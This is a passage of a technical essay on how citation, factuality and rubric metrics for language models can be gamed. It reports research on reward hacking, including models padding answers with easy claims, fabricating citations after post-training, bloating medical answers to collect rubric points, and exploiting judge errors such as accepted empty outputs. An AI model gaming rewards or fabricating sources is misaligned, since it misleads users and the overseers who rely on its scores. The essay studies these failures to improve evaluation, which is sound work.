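The evidence for the original claims is the same in every row. Recall is the hardest percentage to change just by rearranging links, but it still rises from 60% to 100% when the writer deletes the 16 unsupported claims. Combining recall and precision into a single score doesn't prevent this, because the deletion raises both to 100%. Readers are better off without any of the six badly cited claims that were false, and some may have been, but the deletion also removes the ten caveats and inferences, which may have helped readers judge how far to trust the rest.

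Adding 40 easy claims, such as the years companies were founded, raises recall to 80%. A new claim raises recall if it is more likely to have support than the average claim already in the report. Conciseness ratios follow the same rule, with length in place of support.

If the measure counts sentences instead of claims, the writer can raise recall without deleting anything. If the writer puts the 16 unsupported claims into four long sentences and gives each of the 24 supported claims its own short sentence, recall is 24 out of 28, or 86%.

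Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of citation checks in *ReportLogic*, arguing that a report can cite accurate statistics and still leave its central claims without adequate support. Their benchmark therefore judges separately whether the evidence bears on the main claims and whether the conclusions include suitable qualifications and counterpoints. Deleting the caveats would give the judge a reason to lower the second score.

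### How benchmarks count citations

ALCE checks whether a passage supports a sentence by using a model trained to tell whether one text implies another. Its verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were relevant according to people, because the model cannot recognise partial support. Training a language model for this score could therefore discourage it from citing a source that supports part of a sentence when another source already supports all of it.

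Precision scores also depend heavily on how precision is defined. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a precision of 39.5% for a set of GPT-3.5 answers under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under its own, although recall is similar under both. Precision figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers share a definition.

DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark for long research reports, measures the share of cited claims that their sources support and the average number of supported citations per report. *DEER* points out that such checks cover only claims that are cited individually. In the reports it examined, only 62.5% of the claims that could be checked against a source had their own citation. The rest relied on a citation elsewhere in the text, such as in the previous sentence. *DEER* traces these claims back to the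 earlier citation, which extends the check to about 91%.

*DEER*'s own measure of factual claims still leaves out claims for which it can't find a source. A claim counts as a failure if its citation doesn't support it, but drops out of the calculation if the writer removes the citation. In the 40-claim report, removing the six bad citations would raise this score from 80% to 100%. *DEER* partly compensates with a separate measure, the share of all claims that have a source, which would fall from 75% to 60%. But that measure also penalises a report for every inference and summary that needs no source.

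*DEER* also scores the number of supporting citations, $N$, on a scale of 1 to 10:

$$\min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\max(N-1,\,0)}{10} \right\rfloor + 1,\; 10\right)$$

The brackets round down, so the score rises by a point at 11 citations, at 21 and so on, and reaches full marks at 91. The score for different sources rises by a point every four sources and reaches full marks at 37. The 40-claim report scores 3 for its 24 supporting citations, and 7 once the writer adds 40 easy claims. The cap limits how much padding can raise the score, since citations after the 91st add nothing. But the formula doesn't account for the length of the report or the difficulty of the question, so a short report with 45 well-chosen citations gets half marks.

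Another part of the score rewards spreading citations evenly across sources. A medical report with 20 citations, 11 to one careful review of all the trials and one to each of nine other papers, would score 7.5 out of 10 for diversity. Citing each of the ten sources twice would score 10, even if the review is by far the best source. These counts are a small part of *DEER*, which also grades reports against 101 rubric items, so a developer would gain little overall by optimising only for them.

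The benchmark's results show that sourcing can improve while analysis gets worse, even without gaming. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's score for information integrity rose from 2.27 to 6.92 out of 10, while its score for analytical soundness fell from 5.70 to 5.14. The developers suggest that outside material can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument.

In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge picks out claims that could affect its verdict on a report, has another model check them against the cited pages, and takes the findings into account in its grading. Because the method doesn't calculate a percentage, easy claims can't dilute the result. But it depends on the judge picking the right claims to check.

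### What a supporting citation does not show

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. If a blog post says that a supplement cures migraines and the report repeats this with a link, the citation counts as a success for both recall and precision. A report can also cite 24 studies that favour a treatment and omit five that found no effect. Every citation would be correct, and the percentages would be the same as if the model had looked for contrary evidence and found none.

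Citations can also be correct but pointless. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), someone asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which add nothing to the question, but none on "three months". If the sources confirm that *The Choice* is a novel, all five citations are correct, and the answer gets a perfect score on a measure that averages over citations.

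A correct citation also doesn't show that the model based its claim on the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced the model in writing it. A model may instead answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees. To test for this, they took short phrases that Cohere's model Command R+ had written with a citation, added each phrase to a different document, and asked the question again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a document, for example, gives the model no good reason to cite that document for a claim about penguins.

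When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chooses citations by matching words. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, although Wallat and colleagues describe it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations the model attaches after the fact, and they tested only one model.

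Results in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) show that ALCE's measures cannot distinguish a model's own citations from those another model adds afterwards. The library's developers removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B and had a separate, much smaller model add new ones. The smaller model had no information about which passages Llama had relied on. Its citations scored 59.8 for recall and precision combined, compared with 59.7 for Llama's own.

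A correct link lets a reader check a single fact, however the writer found the source. It is less helpful for checking a conclusion, because a writer who decides first and looks for support afterwards will usually find some, and has little reason to look for sources that disagree. A high citation score then reflects how easy it is to find agreement more than how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

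### Why the number of citations pays

People seem to reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two AI systems with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In a statistical model of the votes, the number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

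These are correlations, and some of the apparent effect of irrelevant citations could be an effect of length, since longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind and users also preferred longer answers. Still, if developers train a model on votes like these, an irrelevant citation may raise the model's reward almost as much as a supporting one.

An invented source could score as well as a real one if the rater doesn't click on it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea with 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The study compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more, but it did not have this effect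 on the three base models. The effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

Longer answers could explain part of this, but asking for citations still had a separate effect when compared with asking for equally long answers. That effect was 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the analysis Naboulsi had registered in advance. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources exist. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

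This fits the idea that training rewards fake citations, but doesn't prove it. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where real sources are hard to find, but this did not happen. The models may also just be following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi says that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Training with citation rewards

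Developers have trained models directly on citation measures since at least 2024 (*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*). *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains a model to search for answers and to admit when it can't find one, uses the term "citation hacking" for citing every document that the search returns. This guarantees that the citations cover any useful evidence the search found. To discourage it, a judge looks for irrelevant citations and assigns a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

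Much depends on the penalty because coverage has a weight of 3 in the reward, while answering correctly or properly abstaining has a weight of 2. The penalty has only four levels, so it may not increase when an answer that already has several irrelevant citations adds one more.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) addresses the problem of deleted caveats. Its judge first checks whether an uncited claim needs a source. A factual claim that needs one gets a recall of 0, while a transition, a summary or a step in the reasoning gets full marks for both recall and precision. In the 40-claim report, the ten caveats and inferences would get full marks. If we average over claims and give the six badly cited ones zero, the report scores 34 out of 40, or 85%.

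But this lets a model raise its score by adding sentences that need no source. Adding 40 transitions and summaries would bring the score to 74 out of 80, or 93%. A model could also learn to phrase factual claims as if they were its own reasoning, so that the judge no longer counts them as needing a source. Whether models actually do this under such a reward has to be tested, and probably depends on what else the reward includes.

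Asking for a single citation leaves much less room for padding. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching or reading a paper, and must choose one paper. The reward depends only on whether the model chooses the paper the author cited. *ATTRICITE* describes this as a proxy for one stage of faithful attribution, identifying the source. A different paper that supports the passage equally well earns nothing, and if the author cited a weak source, the model has to find it to earn the reward.

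### Repeated and obvious facts

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, whether or not the answer cites anything. The best-known version, FActScore (2023), splits a model's biography of a person into small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. It has the same weakness as citation recall. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human would get a perfect score.

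Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to write biographies, training one copy of each on examples full of obvious statements and another on examples that repeat easy facts. They also developed a fix called CORE, which filters the claims before they are checked.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
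| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored much higher with obvious statements than Mistral-7B did with normal biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. The gains were also much smaller where normal answers already scored well. On medical questions, with a similar measure, normal answers from Mistral-7B scored 83.4% and obvious ones 83.6%. The experiment shows that empty text can get a high score, but not that a model trained on the score would discover this by itself, since Jiang and colleagues supplied the examples.

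CORE selects a set of claims in which no claim implies another, which removes repetition. To remove obvious statements, it starts from a list $H$ of things that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim $c$ the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is 99% likely given the list has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. The method chooses the set with the highest total weight and drops claims that follow from the list. This works well against the two tricks in the table. The method would still count an unusual fact that has nothing to do with the question, unless the evaluator adds a check for relevance, which Jiang and colleagues also offer.

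### Adding recall with F1@K

Short answers are another way to get high precision, because one correct sentence scores 100%. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called F1@K in 2024 to prevent this. It assumes that a good answer contains $K$ correct facts. With $T$ claims, of which $S$ are correct, precision is $S/T$ and recall is $S/K$, up to a maximum of 1. The score is their harmonic mean, which for $S \le K$ simplifies to

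$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Suppose that the 24 supported claims in the 40-claim report are the correct ones and that $K$ is 40. The original report then scores 0.60. Deleting the other 16 claims raises the score to only 0.75, compared with a perfect score before the repair, because recall stays at 60%. Adding 40 easy claims to the original report instead raises its score to 0.89. The repair therefore reduces the gain from deletion but still rewards padding, since any correct fact counts towards $K$.

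It also encourages guessing. Adding a claim that is correct with probability $q$ raises the expected score if

$$\frac{S+q}{T+1+K} > \frac{S}{T+K} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{S}{T+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

At a score of 0.60, adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of being correct raises the expected score. Under plain precision, the chance would have to exceed 60%. This incentive ends once the answer has $K$ correct facts, but $K$ is hard to choose. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, criticise a similar measure that sets $K$ to the median number of claims for a whole dataset, because some questions need far fewer facts than others. They therefore report the number of correct claims directly.

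### What training on factuality does

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give more factual answers, first using a form of best-of-n selection. For each training question they generated ten answers, kept the one with the highest factual precision and fine-tuned the model on it. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, partly because the answers contained fewer claims, and the average number of correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

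They then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

where $F$ is the number of correct claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. Setting $\lambda$ or $\mu$ to zero switches off detail or relevance. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

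| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

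The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and many more correct claims than the original, but the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A developer who looked only at precision and the number of correct claims would have picked this model as the best.

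Training for precision alone did not shorten answers the way best-of-ten selection had. One reason may be the 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Because of it, an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.50, while one with 50 correct claims scores 0.98, so the formula discourages very short answers.

Adding the relevance term restored the win rate and lowered precision by less than two points. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold brought the irrelevant facts back. The relevance reward came from the original 8-billion-parameter model and the win rates came from GPT-4o, so the improvement isn't limited to the judge used in training. But Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, and a win rate from a language model is itself a proxy.

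*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts for each question, rather than for every correct claim. A list of facts about immigration law would therefore earn little on a question about Leon Wildes. But to avoid slow web searches during training, the method bases its reward on verified facts that the original model could already state. The paper acknowledges that this differs from the measure used in the final evaluation. An important fact that the original model couldn't state may earn nothing for coverage, even if the trained model states it correctly.

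## Checklists that pay for mentions

A model can game a rubric even if the judge never makes a mistake. The rubric may not list a fault in the answer, and because the score is a sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a user who asks what could be causing their neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, while repeating the user's statement that the pain came after a car accident earns 8.

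The rubric gives 59 points for recognising an emergency, 118 for explaining possible causes, 36 for describing the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. A short answer that sends the user to hospital and meets every emergency criterion, but no others, scores 25%. A long essay on causes and tests that never says the situation is urgent can score 75%. Both scores follow from the point values, so a better judge would not change them.

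### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, the panel read each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7.

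The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The panel confirmed that the trained model met more of the rubric, so mistakes by the training judge don't fully explain its higher score. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric.

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
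| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, which is the aspect a checklist measures most directly. Each of the three judges preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

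Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *Eat Your Precision*, where they trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different training judge. The model's share of rubric points rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, the trained model beat the original only 3.1% of the time.

Both teams gave the rubric-free judges the same instructions, which told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Rubric-trained answers typically have this fault, so a judge with more neutral instructions might have rated them more favourably. When Ryu and colleagues used different instructions to judge models they had trained with modified rewards, one model's win rate against the original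 rose from 14.3% to 65.2%, and another's from 20.7% to 88.6%. They did not repeat the test for the model trained with the ordinary rubric reward. The exact percentages are therefore not very informative, but the large fall in conciseness is harder to attribute to the wording of the instructions, since the answers did become much longer.

### What the rubrics list

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics give too much weight to what an answer includes and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carry 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding a fault, carry 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. The table shows how much of each kind the model being trained satisfied before and after training.

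| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

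The model improved most on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can add to almost any answer. They carry a twelfth of the weight but account for about a fifth of the total gain. Among the criteria about content, specific statements improved least, but they carry so much weight that they still contributed almost half of the gain. The model also became worse at avoiding particular faults, but this lowered its score by only about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, while the total score rose by 13.5.

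The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer about venous ulcers, but not every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. Presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight even on HealthBench, where physicians could deduct points for faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Keeping the prompt the same matters because hard prompts tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the effect of training. When the model met more presence criteria, its answers tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong showed no association with presence criteria. Meeting more absence criteria was not associated with longer answers. The later answers probably contained more errors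 mainly because they made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They found a smaller effect on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and they consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the model had not trained on them and the rubric-free judges did not see them. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers were shorter on HealthBench prompts, averaging 3,444 characters compared with 5,778 on the main test.

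### Higher coverage and less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to adding points. It measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which were not part of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different developer than the training judge, graded both.

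GRPO training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage but more than halved its appropriateness. Its answers became about four times as long, averaging 11,700 characters. The appropriateness score of an 8-billion-parameter version fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the 4B experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. There was no sign of the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models, although one lasting fewer than 50 steps would not have shown up.

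One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One requires an emergency referral that is not so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the model either to get the information it needs to judge the urgency or to explain what to do in each likely situation. If the model had asked the baby's age, the parent could have answered in two words, and the model's next reply would have been much more useful than pages of general information.

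### Equal reward at unequal cost

The reason for this behaviour, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is that a sum pays the same for a point however hard it is to earn. If all points are positive and the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If two criteria carry the same number of points, raising $p_i$ by a given amount adds the same to the expected score for either one. Suppose that deciding correctly how urgently the user needs care earns as many points as reminding them to drink water. If a given amount of training can raise the chance of a correct decision from 40% to 45%, or the chance of the reminder from 20% to 80%, training the reminder adds twelve times as much to the expected score. The reminder is easier to train because the model can learn to include it by habit, whereas the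 decision requires clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have.

GRPO adds to the problem because it compares answers within a group. If all eight answers to a prompt get the decision wrong, none earns credit for it, so that criterion doesn't affect which answers training favours. The reminder does affect this if only some of the answers include it. The model can therefore learn the easy criteria long before it produces a correct decision that training could reinforce.

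This argument concerns what the reward favours and does not prove that training must end there. An edit test on the untrained model's answers and results from a different scoring method both support it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that very different patterns of verdicts can produce the same sum. They replaced the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved results on hard medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points, and by 1.7 points on average across all criteria and four benchmarks. The larger gain on hard criteria is what one would expect if a plain sum neglects them.

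### Missing criteria or additive scoring

The two explanations lead to different repairs. If the rubric lacks criteria for important faults, its authors should add them. If the problem is that points are summed, the same criteria should work better when points for one can no longer make up for points missed on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests both ideas with controls. Every trained result in the table is an average of three runs. Coverage differs slightly from the earlier figures because the table includes only conversations for which all these models have scores.

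| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

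Grouping is the cleanest test of the effect of adding up scores for separate criteria, because it keeps the wording of every criterion but gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all the criteria in it. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and the worst of its three runs was better than the best run with the ordinary sum. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give the answer a single grade from 1 to 10 recovered slightly more, but this is weaker evidence about addition, because the judge can then also mark an answer down for faults that are not on the list.

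Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness almost unchanged, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model brought the length down to 4,100 characters and appropriateness up to 49.3, though coverage was then only 1.8 points higher than before training. Length may therefore matter more than the 42% cut suggests, but it doesn't explain all of the loss in appropriateness, because grouping restored much more of it with answers only about a tenth shorter.

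The new weights were probably too mild to test whether weighting can work. They tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the list, and removed or penalised about a quarter of the others. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the remaining ordinary ones would still have outweighed the critical ones by about 65 to 40. Easy criteria can compensate for a missed vital one unless it is worth more points than all of them combined.

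The added criterion asked the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did, without changing how checklist points are combined. With both this criterion and the overall rating, appropriateness reached 44.1, close to what the two separate gains would give if added together. The paper attributes most of the problem to adding up checklist points, but these figures suggest that faults missing from the checklist matter about as much. The comparison somewhat favours the new criterion, because it asks for nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used to measure appropriateness.

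Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every claim to be correct and the other requiring every part of the answer to be necessary. The trained model's win rate against the original model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing absence criteria raised it to 8.5%.

The weights could explain the difference. The criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to medical rubrics that have about 26 each, so the additions have little influence unless their weights are unusually large. Both criteria are also all-or-nothing. An answer with two unnecessary sentences fails just as one with twenty does, so a model that writes long answers gains nothing by removing only some of the padding.

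Ryu and colleagues did much better when they judged every sentence. They calculated the share of sentences that were both correct and needed to meet the rubric, and combined it with coverage in a harmonic mean, which F1@K also uses. The win rate rose to 68.0%. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, but a sum can evidently discourage padding too if the deduction grows with every bad sentence. With a simple average of the two parts, 55.3% of sentences were correct and necessary, compared with 53.2% for the harmonic mean and 25.5% for the ordinary rubric reward. Coverage was lower, though, at 26.2% instead of 32.5%.

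Both repairs are needed. Grouping has no effect on a fault that no criterion covers, such as putting the advice to call an ambulance after two thousand characters of background. Adding a criterion against that fault does little if a response can easily make up the lost points on other criteria.

### Why not require everything

Medical and dental schools have long faced the same problem with human candidates. In a common type of clinical exam, the OSCE, students move between short practical tasks while an examiner ticks off a checklist. Mullan, Rolland and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals*, mention the concern that a student can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass. An earlier criticism was that checklists reward thoroughness over skill, and Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) concluded, in the words of their title, that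 *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Later results with doctors in training have been more favourable to checklists.

Examiners call scoring compensatory if good marks in one part can offset bad marks in another, and conjunctive if candidates must pass every part. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable. If an examiner wrongly fails a candidate on one of ten parts, the candidate fails the whole exam under conjunctive scoring but loses only a few marks under compensatory scoring.

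Strict requirements have a similar weakness in training. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that apply only if another criterion is met. For instance, an answer should not earn credit for using evidence if the evidence is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three ways of combining the same kind of verdicts. On 500 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 56.7 when training used a plain sum, 54.6 when it removed all credit after a failed prerequisite, and 62.9 when it reduced the credit in proportion to the judge's doubt. Removing all credit also did worse than the sum on the other two benchmarks and with a second model. These are rubric scores too, so they don't show whether readers would prefer the answers.

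One compromise is to keep adding up the criteria but cap the total when an important one fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, marks some criteria as blockers, and an agent that fails one cannot score above a cap such as 60%. A few basic conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, are gates, and failing any of them gives a score of zero. In the car accident example, a 60% cap would lower the score of the essay that never mentions urgency from 75% to 60%, still far above the 25% for the short answer that sends the user to hospital. Ranking the short answer higher would require a gate or a cap below 25%.

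### Where the reversal does not appear

Training on a summed rubric does not make answers worse in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and creative or practical writing. It scored their answers on four general criteria, such as dealing with the request first and leaving out needless material. Two judges also compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, counting only pairs with a clear winner.

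| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training improved the answers by every measure in the table. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's science answers covered more but were less focused. Even among those DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed its own check for needless material, compared with at least 35% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently rated the extra content as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A researcher who wants a survey of methods might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a parent asking about a baby's fever would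 not.

The experiment cannot show how much of the difference between domains comes from the rubrics. The science rubrics had 7.5 criteria per question on average and included deductions, while those in the other domains had 27 to 32 criteria with positive points. The paper does not establish why writing improved.

None of the training judges was perfect, so the results do not completely isolate the effect of the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, overall ratings fell more than twice as far with a weaker training judge. The judges that compared the final answers were also all models. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65). The gap was wider on criteria about how detailed an answer to a complex question should be (0.45 compared with 0.57), which are close to the point in dispute.

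Rubric training did better in a different field when human experts compared the answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and gave them an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. The experts also rated the plans against rubric items, which may have drawn their attention to what the model had learned to include. But a research plan probably benefits from covering many requirements, and a reader has time to study it.

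## Judges that give credit that was not earned

Even a rubric that covers every important fault can reward a bad answer if the training judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, as happened with the empty physics derivation. A mistaken "yes" does more harm in training than a mistaken "no". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which deals with programs that check answers, links false positives more directly than false negatives to reward hacking, because false positives let a model earn a high reward without solving the task. The model can learn to exploit these errors without seeing the judge's code or instructions, because in ordinary training it writes many answers and gets a score for each.

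### Which mistakes training can use

Many of the judge's mistakes have little effect on training. If the judge wrongly credits all eight answers in a GRPO group with meeting the same criterion, their ranking stays the same and the error doesn't affect training. Random errors favour different answers at different times, so they mostly cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, includes an experiment that flipped verdicts question by question. Training still worked at flip rates of up to 40%, sometimes with a delay, although one Llama model collapsed at 30%.

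A judge's mistakes do harm when the model can learn to write something that triggers them. In another experiment in the synthesis, models found such a trigger on their own, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. The judge was accepting empty outputs, which made up 88% of its false positives. But unearned reward doesn't always do damage. When a model learned from leaky software tests, its training reward rose while its accuracy on new problems stayed about the same.

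A judge's mistakes are especially easy for a model to learn to exploit when they occur across many prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that gaming increased when an error applied to more prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A sentence claiming that an answer is complete fits almost any prompt, so a judge that accepts the claim offers the same unearned points thousands of times.

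The outcome also depends on how common the errors are at the start of training. Suppose a checker accepts a share $p$ of the answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers is wrong. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 40% to 60% while $q$ rises from 50% to 70%, this share falls from 20% to 18%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training when $q$ started at 50%, but both rose when it started at 10%. These experiments used a single verdict per answer, so the numbers don't carry over directly to rubrics with many criteria.

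### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate training judges on answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of their panel of three frontier models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the panel and how often it gave credit that the panel refused.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: unearned credit | Science: agreement | Science: unearned credit |
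|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
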